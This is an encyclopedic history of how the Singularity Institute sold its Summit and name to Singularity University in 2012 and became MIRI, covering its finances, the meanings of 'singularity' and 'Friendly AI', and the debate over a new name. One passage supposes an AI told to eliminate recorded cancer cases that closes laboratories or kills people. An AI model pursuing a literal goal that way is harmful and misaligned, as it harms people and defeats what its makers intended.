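# How the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and "Friendly AI" became "alignment"

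## The Singularity Institute and its vocabulary before 2012

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. For its first twelve years it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which its staff shortened to SIAI and later to Singularity Institute. In December 2012 it sold its yearly conference and the "Singularity" brand to a separate organisation, Singularity University, and the next month it renamed itself. Its central technical term also changed. The institute had long described its goal as "Friendly AI", but in December 2014 its researchers published an agenda for "aligning" superintelligence (a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) with human interests. Inside the institute, "Singularity"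 and "Friendly AI" had fairly exact meanings, but other people used them much more loosely.

### Founders and mission

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, incorporated the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who also provided the money. In January 2000 he had posted a strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, to several futurist mailing lists. It proposed a Singularity Institute to administer a software project, which would start with a new programming language called Flare and an AI architecture and work up to programs that optimise themselves.

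The founders meant to build the machine and said so openly in their early fundraising. When the institute obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky told prospective donors in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity". It planned to do this with a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which its makers would develop and teach until it became the first AI beyond human level.

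American charities file an annual tax return, Form 990, which has a line for their primary exempt purpose. According to Timelines Wiki's transcription of the returns, the institute's entry for 2000 to 2006 was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it changed this to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", where "Artificial General Intelligence" means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. A longer statement for 2010 to 2012 included developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, fostering a research community around the subject, and improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

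So the institute had shifted partly from creating a machine to working out its theory well before it changed its name. It had also replaced "Friendly" with "safe" in its filed mission seven years before the agenda on alignment, although it kept using "Friendly AI" in most of its other writing. None of the three wordings includes the word "singularity".

Short histories of MIRI, which tend to say it was founded to speed up AI and turned to caution later, are partly right. Timelines Wiki dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. But the word "Friendly" appears in the first tax return, and by June 2001 he had published a detailed treatment of how to design a benevolent AI. The return is weak evidence of what the founders thought in July 2000, because an organisation normally files its return for 2000 during 2001.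 The later shift towards reducing risk is easier to see. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by the charity evaluator, gave the mission as lowering the risks of creating AI that far surpasses human abilities. In 2011 the Singularity Institute itself used two words of its later name when it wrote that it existed to ensure that the effects of "advanced machine intelligence" are beneficial for society.

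Yudkowsky was the institute's main thinker and held the title of research fellow, while other people ran the organisation. Tyler Emerson was executive director from 2004 to early 2009. Under him, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area and gained its best-known donor, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Michael Vassar announced in February 2009 that he was president, and he represented the institute to outsiders. The view of the institute in GiveWell's post was based on two blogs and conversations with Vassar. In 2012 Vassar left to co-found MetaMed, a company offering personalised medical research.

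Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director from that November until 2015, so both changes of name happened during his tenure. In a 2012 comment quoted by Timelines Wiki, he recalled that as an intern he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside "and it wasn't pretty". One known failure was financial, as the institute reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009.

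### Three meanings of "singularity"

The institute's name included "Singularity," a word that several groups used for different things. In a talk at the institute's 2007 conference and an essay the same month, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the uses into three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim."

The institute itself used "the Singularity" to mean the *intelligence explosion*. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treats "the Singularity" as a later name for it. The reasoning is that intelligence produces technology, so if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest humans, those minds could design still smarter ones. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that this process behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more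 than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led on average to only 0.9 of another, the gains would die out after totaling ten times the first; at 1.1, they would keep growing until they reached a physical limit. Because the work would by then be running on transistors rather than human neurons, Yudkowsky expected intelligence to rise very fast, though not necessarily smoothly.

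The *event horizon* sense comes from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer whom Yudkowsky credits with the word itself. It holds that the arrival of smarter-than-human minds limits how far people can foresee the future. Anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play at its level, and by the same reasoning nobody of human intelligence can predict what a superhuman mind will do. The strong form of the claim is that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable.

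*Accelerating change* is the sense of "singularity" associated with inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, each advance in technology speeds up the next, so the future will bring more change than people expect, since they expect roughly as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. In the strong form, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The standard examples, listed in LessWrong's reference entry on the singularity, are Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045, while the institute wrote of reducing the risk of catastrophe "should such an event eventually occur".

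Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because he is predicting what minds smarter than his own will do. He also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because such minds would make progress faster than Moore's law predicts. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three together into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he thought readers invented after seeing a blog post about a newspaper article: that some nerds expected an unspecified huge event, and that the whole thing was "geek religion".

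The general public was most likely to have met Kurzweil's sense of "singularity", which he set out at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book published a year before the institute held its first conference. Nobody seems to have measured which meaning ordinary readers had in mind, so the book's influence here is a matter of judgement, but it is hard to think of an equally influential source. The institute had blog posts and conference papers in those years, but no comparable popular account of the intelligence explosion. To someone who knew only Kurzweil, its name suggested an institute for the study of exponential trends.

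### What "Friendly" meant

The capital letter in "Friendly AI" marked a technical term. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" for "benevolent" and asked whether a new mind would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". The word "uncaring" is important because a machine can do great harm without hating anyone if its goals give no weight to human welfare. The term had little to do with friendliness in the everyday sense of a pleasant manner or a willingness to chat.

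By the end of the decade, the institute's working definition of a Friendly AI was a system with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while it improves itself. The stability condition comes from the idea of a seed AI. If a program writes its successor, and the successor writes another, then no human programmer wrote the system that finally matters, and a small error in how goals pass from one version to the next could be large by the end. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* addressed what the goals should be. Roughly, he suggested that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, so that its programmers would not have to write down a finished morality.

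A system can follow its instructions without error and still not be Friendly. Suppose the makers of a very capable system give it one goal, to bring the number of newly recorded cancer cases to zero. It could look for cures, but closing every diagnostic laboratory would be quicker, and killing everybody who might get cancer would be more reliable. Closing the laboratories or killing people would fully meet the stated goal. The system would not be Friendly, because the goal its makers wrote down was not what they cared about and nothing in the system corrected for that.

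The term "Friendly AI" reached a leading textbook in December 2009, when the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* mentioned both it and Yudkowsky. In December 2011, a month after becoming executive director, Muehlhauser launched an introductory website called Friendly-AI.com, according to Timelines Wiki.

### The institute's work by 2012

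Most people who had heard of the institute knew it as the organizer of the Singularity Summit. *Singularity Summit*, MIRI's archive page for the conference, says the institute founded it in 2006 with Kurzweil and Thiel. The first Summit lasted one day and was held at Stanford University. The conference then grew to two days in most years, with about 25 speakers and more than 800 attendees. It stayed in the Bay Area through 2008, then alternated between New York (2009 and 2011) and San Francisco (2010 and 2012).

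The programme always extended beyond the institute's mission, and little of it was about Friendly AI. In 2012 Steven Pinker spoke on the history of violence, Linda Avey on personal genomics and Carl Zimmer on viruses, and Muehlhauser gave a talk called "The Singularity, Promise and Peril". The archive's list of talks includes Kurzweil in all seven years and Yudkowsky in five, but it does not include Yudkowsky in 2012.

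The Summit also brought in money, but its costs had been rising along with its income, and Brandon Reinhart judged that it had little net effect on the budget. Reinhart, an outsider deciding whether to donate, went through the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He found that the conference was free until 2008, that it accounted for all of the institute's programme income, and that it first produced a surplus in 2010. ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*) shows programme income rising from $158,891 in 2010 to $282,134 in 2011, when it made up 30% of revenue, and to $295,086 in 2012. Donations kept the institute going, and came to $664,211 in 2011. In the earlier years a handful of people gave most of them. In 2007, for example, Thiel and two others contributed $323,000 between them. Reinhart valued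 the Summit chiefly as publicity, since it made strange ideas familiar and brought possible donors and researchers together. He had decided to donate by the time he wrote, and he was open about his enthusiasm.

The institute gained a second audience through LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. The blog grew out of the Sequences, a long series of essays he had been writing for *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. The essays dealt mostly with probability, evidence and how human judgement goes wrong, on the theory that people who could think clearly about these subjects could think clearly about AI. LessWrong also helped the institute recruit, and many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program, which brought people in for several weeks of joint research, had first come across the institute through the site. By 2011 the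 institute was also training people in person at "rationality boot camps". In spring 2012 it announced that this work was becoming a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. The institute had therefore begun to hand over one of its main activities before the Summit changed hands.

Research was the smallest part of the institute's visible output. Its list of papers and talks for 2009, which Reinhart reproduces, has ten titles. Four are talks given at its own Summit and one is an invited talk at the Santa Fe Institute. Of the five papers, four went to two conferences on computing and philosophy, with subjects such as arms control and machine ethics. Only the fifth, by the visiting fellow Peter de Blanc, is recognisably the kind of mathematics that later filled the 2014 agenda. It asks whether expected-utility calculations converge for an idealised AI. One year's list is limited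 evidence about a decade, but the institute compiled it and had good reason to include everything it legitimately could.

### Singularity University

In 2009 Kurzweil used a TED talk to announce Singularity University, another organisation named after the singularity. His co-founder was Peter Diamandis, who had spoken at the Singularity Summit the year before and headed the X Prize Foundation, which offers large cash prizes for feats of engineering. Singularity University began as a nonprofit with a ten-week summer course on using fast-changing technologies against global problems, and was not an accredited university. Its sponsors included Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech. By the summer of 2012 it was preparing to become a for-profit company.

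Singularity University and the Singularity Institute had different subjects, audiences and concerns. The university taught its students about accelerating change and what it would make possible. The institute was concerned with a single event, which might or might not come soon and which it thought could end very badly. Their names did not show these differences, and Kurzweil's involvement in both made them look closer than they were. He co-founded both the university and the institute's conference, the Summit, where he spoke again in October 2012, two months before the university bought it.

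## The December 2012 sale to Singularity University

### How the deal came about

Singularity University approached the institute in late 2011 about buying the Summit, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), and the deal closed in December 2012. The approach came around the time Muehlhauser became executive director. The institute did not agree to negotiate until mid-2012, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a self-assessment from around the start of 2014.

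The institute later said that it had tied its shift from outreach to research to this sale. When it entered negotiations, it provisionally decided to do less outreach if the deal closed, and it would have kept running the Summit if Singularity University had not bought it. In a December 2012 letter, Muehlhauser told supporters that the institute had spent twelve years mostly on building a movement and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The two accounts are compatible, but in the later one the timing of the pivot depended on finding a buyer. The later account deserves more weight on this point because the December letter was also an appeal for donations and had to present the change as the institute's own plan.

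The institute ran the conference as usual during the talks. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) advertised two-day tickets at $635 for the Summit of 13 and 14 October at the Nob Hill Masonic Center in San Francisco. After the sale, the institute gave Michael Vassar, its former president, much of the credit for building an event that was attractive to a buyer. It called the result "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit", using the start-up founders' term for selling a company.

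### What changed hands

Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase in a press release on 6 December. The Singularity Institute gave its own account in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

| Item | Singularity University | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| The Summit | The university has acquired it | The same |
| The "Singularity Institute" brand | The university will acquire it | No mention of a sale |
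| The domain singularity.org | Goes to the university with the brand | No mention |
| The institute's name | The institute will continue "under a new brand to be determined" | The institute will change its name "to reduce brand confusion" |
| Later Summits | The institute will co-produce them "in some succeeding years" | The same words |
| Price | Not given | Not given |
| Use of the money | Growth of the institute's technical research | Most of it goes into a fund for a "Friendly AI team" |

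The institute ran its website at singularity.org only from July 2012 to February 2013, and had been there for about five months when it announced the sale. The site drew an average of 14,843 visitors a month. The institute moved to that address at roughly the time negotiations began, but it is unclear whether the two were connected.

Neither party announced a new name on 6 December. MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), a fundraising post with the same date, asks for donations to the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" in the version now on the institute's website. Someone evidently inserted the new name afterwards, since the same passage still has the abbreviation "SI".

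Neither side specified how many years the promise to co-produce the Summit covered or what the institute would contribute. A year later, MIRI expected to co-produce the event for "the next couple years" with minimal effort, and expected the university to decide when to hold it.

The two accounts share much of their wording, including the phrase about co-production and most of a sentence about passing the conference to an organisation committed to its quality. They differ most over the brand. The university announced that it was acquiring the brand and the domain, while the institute told its supporters only that it would change its name. In January the institute again wrote that it had sold the Summit, and did not list the name among the things sold.

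On either account the institute had to give up its name, since it too described the change as "part of the agreement". The accounts differ on what the university bought. A sale of the brand would have let the university use the name "Singularity Institute" or stop others from using it, and would have prevented the institute from going back to it later. A mere promise by the institute to rename itself would have given the university no right to the old name. The university's version is more convincing because it is more specific and includes the domain. The institute could have prevented confusion by no longer using singularity.org, without handing it over. It would also be odd for Muehlhauser to supply a statement for a press release that misdescribed the contract he had just agreed.

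The institute's wording was therefore incomplete, though hardly deceptive, because the university's release was public. Someone who read only the newsletter would think the institute changed its name because it had sold a conference, when the sale also included the old name. The contract also explains the timing. People at the institute had wanted to drop "singularity" before, but from December 2012 they were obliged to, though they could still choose the replacement themselves.

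### The reasons each side gave

Rob Nail, Singularity University's chief executive, expected the Summit to add to the university's teaching material, supply of new ventures and international network. The university planned to expand the conference around its own eight tracks of study, which included energy, biotechnology, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. AI shared one track with robotics, so the institute's subject would have become an even smaller part of the event than before. Nail also said that the university was proud to support serious research on the implications of AI, and he thought the institute was well respected for such work.

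Muehlhauser gave his reasons in the same release, saying that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the founders set up the institute to study the science and ethics of self-improving AI. This is partly right. Vinge's sense of the word was older than the institute, so the range of meanings had changed less than the public's familiarity with Kurzweil's sense, which Singularity University had helped to spread.

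He also said that the money would help the institute's technical research grow, and that the institute was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. This was a practical reason to sell the Summit, which took staff time and, on Reinhart's reading of the accounts up to 2009, had brought in little after costs. It was a reason to change the institute's name only because the buyer wanted the name as well.

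Muehlhauser said the institute changed its name to prevent future confusion with Singularity University. The confusion continued after the sale. When the institute told one correspondent that the university had bought the Summit, the correspondent replied by offering the institute a product "now that you have acquired" it. But the risk of confusion doesn't explain why the institute was the one to change its name, since it had used the word "Singularity" for nine years longer. The university kept the word because it had paid for it and had a use for it, which the institute no longer did.

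Muehlhauser's statement in the joint press release did not mention how far the two organisations differed over the dangers of AI. He could hardly have done so in an announcement shared with an organisation whose chancellor was Kurzweil. The statement is therefore good evidence of the reasons the institute was willing to give in public, but weaker evidence that it had no others.

### The price

Neither organisation gave a price in its announcement. In January MIRI described the proceeds only as "a sizable chunk of funding". The institute's tax returns narrow the possibilities without settling the matter. These are the main lines of its income as extracted by ProPublica:

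| Year | Donations | Programme income | Sales of assets | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $946,356 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,633,946 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $1,722,383 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $6,794 | −$129,329 | $1,127,845 |

Programme income almost disappeared in 2013, as expected after the institute stopped selling conference tickets. In 2012 the institute reported a gain of $332,324 on sales of assets, which may well be a payment from Singularity University. It had reported no gain or loss on such sales in 2010 or 2011, and it earned just $481 from investments in 2012, so it probably had few securities to sell that year.

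The figure for 2013 is harder to interpret. According to its tax return for 2014, the institute held $512,105 in "other securities" at the start of that year, and its reported loss for 2014 came entirely from selling securities. Some or all of the 2013 gain could also have come from selling securities. If both years' gains came from the sale of the Summit, they would total $698,130. But ProPublica doesn't label either amount as connected with the Summit, so this total is only a conjecture about the price.

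The accounting method adds to the uncertainty. Until 2014 the institute kept its books on a cash basis, counting income when the money arrived, so if the university paid in instalments, the price would be spread over several returns. When the institute changed its method, it calculated a correction of $663,840 for items the old method had treated differently. That could include money the university still owed, but it could equally be something else, such as unpaid pledges from donors.

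A table of the previous five years' income in the 2014 return gives a larger figure, $1,000,268 in investment income for 2012, but it would be a mistake to treat this as the sale price. It conflicts with the other figures for 2012, when all the institute's revenue apart from donations came to $627,891. The return has no explanation for the discrepancy.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists independent accountant's review reports for 2012 and 2013. An organisation would normally explain a large one-off sale in the notes to such accounts. The tax figures alone do not give a reliable amount for the deal.

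### The fund for a "Friendly AI team"

In December 2012 the institute announced that most of the proceeds from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not support daily operations or other programmes. In January it called this a special fund for Friendly AI researchers. It had already held a week-long mathematics workshop with four participants in November, partly to test ideas about the best size for such a team.

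Both announcements accompanied a campaign in which major donors would match gifts up to $115,000. Supporters who had just heard about the sale might have concluded that the institute no longer needed them, so it had good reason to tell them that most of the new money was unavailable for running costs. The institute may have been sincere about the earmark, but it did not give supporters an amount, a timetable or the names of the people it would pay, so they had little to check the earmark against.

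The fund is hard to trace after January 2013. The 2014 return lists all of the institute's net assets at the start of that year, $1,778,189, as unrestricted. That total could have included the fund, because American nonprofit accounts treat money as restricted only when donors impose conditions on it, not when an organisation sets it aside by its own decision. The return is therefore not evidence that the institute had spent the fund or broken its promise.

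The institute probably spent little of the proceeds of the sale in 2013. Its expenses fell from $1,314,099 in 2012 to $702,093 in 2013, and donations alone were almost twice that amount. Its net assets more than doubled. In 2014 it hired two full-time research fellows, the kind of appointment it had created the fund for, but the return does not show whether the proceeds paid their salaries. The money most likely went into the institute's reserves and later helped to pay for researchers, which would have been broadly in keeping with the promise.

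### The Summit and the name after the sale

Singularity University did not hold a Summit in 2013 and had not scheduled another by the time MIRI reviewed that year. MIRI could no longer easily have organised one itself. Amy Willey, its chief operating officer, who had run the conference from 2010 to 2012, moved to Michigan at the end of 2012 and left the staff.

As far as its own reports show, the institute did not help run a Summit in 2014 either. In its tax return, it listed that year's outreach as a book, four talks at the Effective Altruism Summit and Retreat (a gathering of people trying to do the most good), a book launch and interviews. If it listed a book launch, it would surely have listed a conference for several hundred people. In its review of 2014, MIRI attributed the decline in outreach to a greater focus on technical research. The October 2012 event seems to have been the last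 Singularity Summit in the original series, and the promised co-production appears not to have happened, at least in the first two years.

The university does not seem to have needed the name "Singularity Institute". In 2013 its new for-profit company incorporated as Singularity Education Group and kept "Singularity University" as its trade name. Owning the older name may still have been useful, because it left one fewer organisation competing for the word "singularity". The institute understood this, writing in January 2013 that the deal gave the university "a key asset in the singularity brand space".

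## Choosing the new name, 2012–2013

### Complaints about the old name

Some of the institute's supporters were uneasy about its name before the sale required it to choose a new one. In a LessWrong discussion that seems to date from Vassar's presidency, one user reported that academics often confused the institute with Singularity University. According to this user, these academics found Kurzweil's ideas about exponential change naive, distrusted a university that charged about $25,000 for two months, and assumed the institute was responsible for both. Another user was often embarrassed to mention the institute's full name because many people took "singularity" as a sign of craziness. A third expected the word to become a catch-all for every exciting prediction about the future.

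The rest of the original name, "for Artificial Intelligence", was also a problem. Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong user who did not speak for the institute, pointed out that the founders chose it before they understood the dangers of AI, so a plain "for" no longer suited them. He recalled a joke from 2008 that the institute should be "for or against" AI, depending on which seemed wiser after careful thought. The shortened form, "Singularity Institute", no longer sounded like advocacy of AI, but people had only the word "Singularity" to tell them what the institute was about.

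### The call for names in June 2012

On 19 June 2012 the institute asked LessWrong's readers for a better name in a post called *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. Muehlhauser probably wrote the post, although someone else had first suggested changing the name.

The post began with a potential supporter who had come across the institute's website and wondered whether to take its mission seriously. He asked an AI researcher for an opinion on the institute's short summary. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and the institute's researchers tended to have no firm view on Moore's law. The author also had a friend in Britain who never used the word "Singularity" when he talked about the risks of AI, because the people he knew thought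 Kurzweil's singularity "a bit mental".

The author admitted to having put little effort into the four names offered: A.I. Impacts Research, Beneficial Architectures Research, the Center for AI Safety and the I.J. Good Institute. The institute planned to collect more suggestions and do some market testing, but it would "almost certainly" not change its name within the next year. It had some reason to expect useful answers, because an earlier LessWrong post had produced the name "Center for Applied Rationality". *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!* had asked for a name for the institute's planned spin-off in rationality training and admitted that the institute had no ideas good enough to mention. A user called beoShaffer suggested the winning name.

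The institute was therefore considering a new name almost six months before it announced the sale. Singularity University had already approached it by then, so the date alone does not rule out a connection between the sale and the search for a new name. The post makes a connection less likely, because its author did not mention Singularity University and based the whole case on how Kurzweil's book had affected the word "singularity". The institute also predicted that it would keep its name, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected to give the name up by the end of the year.

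A month after asking for alternative names, the institute moved its website to singularity.org. This is further evidence that it had no firm plan, since it was still putting effort into the word "singularity" while considering whether to drop it. According to Timelines Wiki, the address already redirected visitors to the institute's FAQ in the summer of 2011.

### Arguments over a replacement

Of the four names, readers liked "Center for AI Safety" best, and its supporters thought it described the institute's work most accurately. Others found "safety" juvenile, and it reminded one reader of parents telling children to fasten their seat belts. Another asked who would want to join people worried about the safety of something that did not exist yet. The name could also mislead, because most people understood "AI" to mean existing programs and might expect the center to work on self-driving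 cars, which the institute had no plans to do. Several readers preferred "AI Risk Reduction", which they thought gave a clearer idea of the work.

One reader thought the I.J. Good Institute, named after the statistician who proposed the intelligence explosion, was the most prestigious choice. Another guessed that none of his friends outside LessWrong had heard of Good, and a third read the name as "the Good Institute", presumably a charity or a religious body. "Beneficial Architectures Research" made people think of earthquakes and better buildings. "A.I. Impacts Research" could be read as a sentence, although some thought it the easiest of the four for a stranger to understand. A project with a similar name, AI Impacts, launched its website in August 2014, according to Timelines Wiki.

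One reader rejected putting safety or friendliness in the name. He had seen a prestigious academic dismiss the institute because of its name, and he thought words about safety would only make newcomers think of Hollywood films. He wanted a name that suggested advanced technical research and perhaps a university connection, like that of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and proposed "Center for Advanced AI Research". Somebody replied that this might frighten people already worried about AI. Another reader thought a respectable name mattered more than a descriptive one, and wanted the institute to imagine its donors and employees boasting about it to their families over dinner.

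One reader gave a different argument for a general name, which was that it would make the institute look more open-minded. If the institute cared mainly about humanity's survival, and worked on AI because it had judged AI to be the greatest threat, a narrow name would hide that reasoning. Outsiders would assume that its founders had started with a passion for AI and found reasons for it afterwards. The reader compared this to GiveWell calling itself "GiveToMalariaCauses".

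A few people wanted to build a name around "Friendly AI". One suggested the Center for Friendly Artificial Intelligence Research, or CFAIR, partly for the pun on fairness. The objection was that "Friendly" was a technical term, and the audience for the name would not know its technical meaning. A defender thought even the everyday meaning gave laymen a useful approximation of the work. An opponent replied that laymen might picture androids designed to be people's friends, or some kind of therapy. Somebody then proposed asking laymen, since everyone in the argument was guessing what they would think.

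Some readers wanted to keep the old name. One asked whether there was any rigorous evidence for such an expensive and risky step, or only anecdotes. He thought the AI researcher might in fact have read the summary, since an early sentence described AI improving itself like a growing snowball, which sounds much like accelerating change. A line about safe AI under the institute's logo and a rewritten summary might have solved the problem for almost nothing. His criticism of the evidence was fair, but the institute could not easily have collected much better evidence. It had heard about the researcher's mistake only through the supporter, and it had no way of knowing about people who dismissed it and never got in touch.

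Other readers defended the existing brand, arguing that the word "Singularity" distinguished the institute from the many academic centres for AI and attracted people who were comfortable with strange ideas and liked to think about the distant future. One reader suggested starting a separate organisation for AI risk and leaving the Singularity Institute to run the Summit, but someone objected that the Summit brought in much of the institute's revenue. The December agreement produced nearly the same division, except that the conference and the old name went to a buyer.

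The harshest critic considered the institute a group of cranks and thought the old name saved outsiders time by making them suspicious. In his view, an organisation that tested names for their effect on donations was removing an honest warning. Two readers asked a moderator to deal with him, but another partly agreed with him that replacing a revealing name with a euphemism looked suspicious. His argument does not fit the incident in the post well, because the AI researcher had rejected a theory that the institute did not hold. It is stronger as a warning about choosing the next name, which could avoid the association with Kurzweil and still make the institute's own unusual beliefs harder to see.

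Nobody in the discussion suggested "Machine Intelligence Research Institute". One person proposed selling the naming rights to a technology company. The institute sold its old name within six months.

### The announcement of 30 January 2013

In *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)*, Muehlhauser (2013) first explained that the institute needed a new name because of its agreement with Singularity University, then gave the reasons for picking this one.

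He expected readers to complain that "MIRI" did not describe the institute's work in detail. He replied that, according to the institute's market research, this was "a feature, not a bug", because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". He did not explain "partisan", but the names from June suggest what he meant. A mathematician who joined a Center for AI Safety would appear to have taken a side on whether AI is dangerous, and might have to defend it to sceptical colleagues, while joining a Machine Intelligence Research Institute would reveal only a subject of study. The institute had a practical reason to care about this difference, since it was trying to recruit mathematicians.

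The researchers had also warned that an organisation's activities can change and that its name should leave room for this. The institute had recently given up both its rationality training and its conference within about a year. But a more specific name, such as "Center for AI Safety", would have suited the institute about as well before these changes as after, because its activities had changed much more than its subject.

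MIRI listed five organisations with general names as models: the Center for Intelligent Systems at Berkeley, the Stanford AI Laboratory (SAIL), the Santa Fe Institute, the Institute for Advanced Study, and MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). The comparison was flattering but only partly apt, because researchers know roughly what to expect from a laboratory at Stanford or MIT, whatever its name, and the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study had long-established reputations. A small charity could not count on people to give a vague name the same benefit of the doubt. Still, these were sensible names to copy if the aim was to look ordinary in a list of research laboratories.

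The name was also easier to spell and pronounce than the old one. Joshua Fox, a supporter who had followed the institute since 2005, described the earlier difficulties in *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a history of the two "Singularity" organisations. He recalled that he had kept typing siai.org for months, although that address belonged to the Self Insurance Association of Illinois.

Muehlhauser's last reason was that "MIRI" reflected a shift towards more technical research. Only the word "Research" could convey this, and only weakly, since almost any institute can claim to do research. The word was at least more accurate than it would have been a year earlier, when the institute still ran a large conference and rationality courses. He added that the mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

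Muehlhauser did not mention Kurzweil or the trouble that "singularity" had caused with AI researchers, which had been the only reasons given in June for a new name. He probably left them out more from tact than because he had changed his mind. Singularity University had just bought the word, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that many of the institute's supporters were fond of it. Telling either group that it made people think of cranks would have been tactless. The published reasons are therefore a better guide to why the institute liked "MIRI" than to why it had wanted to drop its old name.

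In the *March Newsletter*, Muehlhauser repeated most of his reasons almost word for word but left out the agreement to change the name. Supporters who had missed the earlier announcements would have concluded that the institute had renamed itself entirely by choice.

### The market research

The institute did some kind of market research between June 2012 and January 2013. It reported that researchers disliked names that sounded narrow or partisan, and that they advised the institute to allow for changes in its work. Its phrase "researchers, in particular" implies that it also asked other people, but it did not report what they said.

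The institute did not publish how many people it asked, how it found them, what it asked them or which names it tested. It also did not claim that anyone preferred "MIRI" to a specific alternative. Its research may have been a proper survey or a few conversations with friendly academics. Either would have been a reasonable way for a small charity to choose a name, but the results cannot support a general claim about how AI researchers of the time felt about the word "safety".

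Several of the people who replied in June had judged the candidate names by how well a layman would understand them. In January Muehlhauser cited only the opinions of people the institute might employ, though laymen, donors and journalists also had to understand the name.

### The new name beside the rejected ones

| Name | What a stranger could learn from it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | The field and a goal | Sounds juvenile; suggests work on self-driving cars |
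| I.J. Good Institute | Nothing, without knowing who Good was | Few people know |
| Beneficial Architectures Research | A goal, but no recognisable field | Sounds like research on buildings |
| A.I. Impacts Research | The field and a question about it | Reads like a sentence; the aim is unclear |
| AI Risk Reduction Institute | The field, a danger and a goal | "AI" covers far more than the institute's subject |
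| Center for Friendly AI Research | The field and a goal, in the institute's jargon | Strangers will misread "Friendly" |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | The field | Would suit any AI laboratory |

The chosen name describes a field rather than a danger or a goal. Fox liked it but thought it might be too broad, because any AI research group could use it, while the institute wanted to make an intelligence explosion go well and was not rushing to build intelligent machines. A stranger reading the name would most naturally assume that the institute was building such machines.

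That assumption would have been right in 2000, and it was still partly right in 2013. The institute's tax return for that year, as transcribed by Timelines Wiki, lists research, raising awareness and giving advice as parts of its mission. The last item is for the institute itself to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals", "as necessary". A name that committed the institute to warning people about AI would not have suited this last purpose well.

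The critic who had complained about euphemisms would have had more reason to object to "MIRI" than to "Center for AI Safety", which at least made it clear that the staff thought AI might be unsafe. People had to read further to learn this about MIRI, and the institute regarded that as an advantage. It probably did help with recruitment, since a researcher who had never heard of the institute might now read a page of its work before forming an opinion. The name was a handicap for public warnings, but the institute had already decided to issue fewer of them.

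### Reactions

Most of the LessWrong users who commented on the announcement approved. One called the name adequate and not especially inspiring, but better than anything he could think of. Another thought "singularity" sounded pseudoscientific and was glad to see it go. A user who disliked the change suspected he was only being nostalgic. Someone asked him whether he would approve if the institute had always been MIRI and now wanted to become the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

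Several people welcomed "machine intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", which one of them found worn out. Fox argued that the institute had got rid of "two taboo words at once". In his experience, software companies had avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" since the early 1990s, when funding and interest in the field collapsed. He had worked for a start-up where nobody used it even internally, although one founder had a doctorate in computer science and another had a master's degree in AI. His account is useful evidence about the software industry, but it probably does not explain the institute's choice. Muehlhauser gave no such reason, and two of the five models he listed, SAIL and CSAIL, have "artificial intelligence" in their names.

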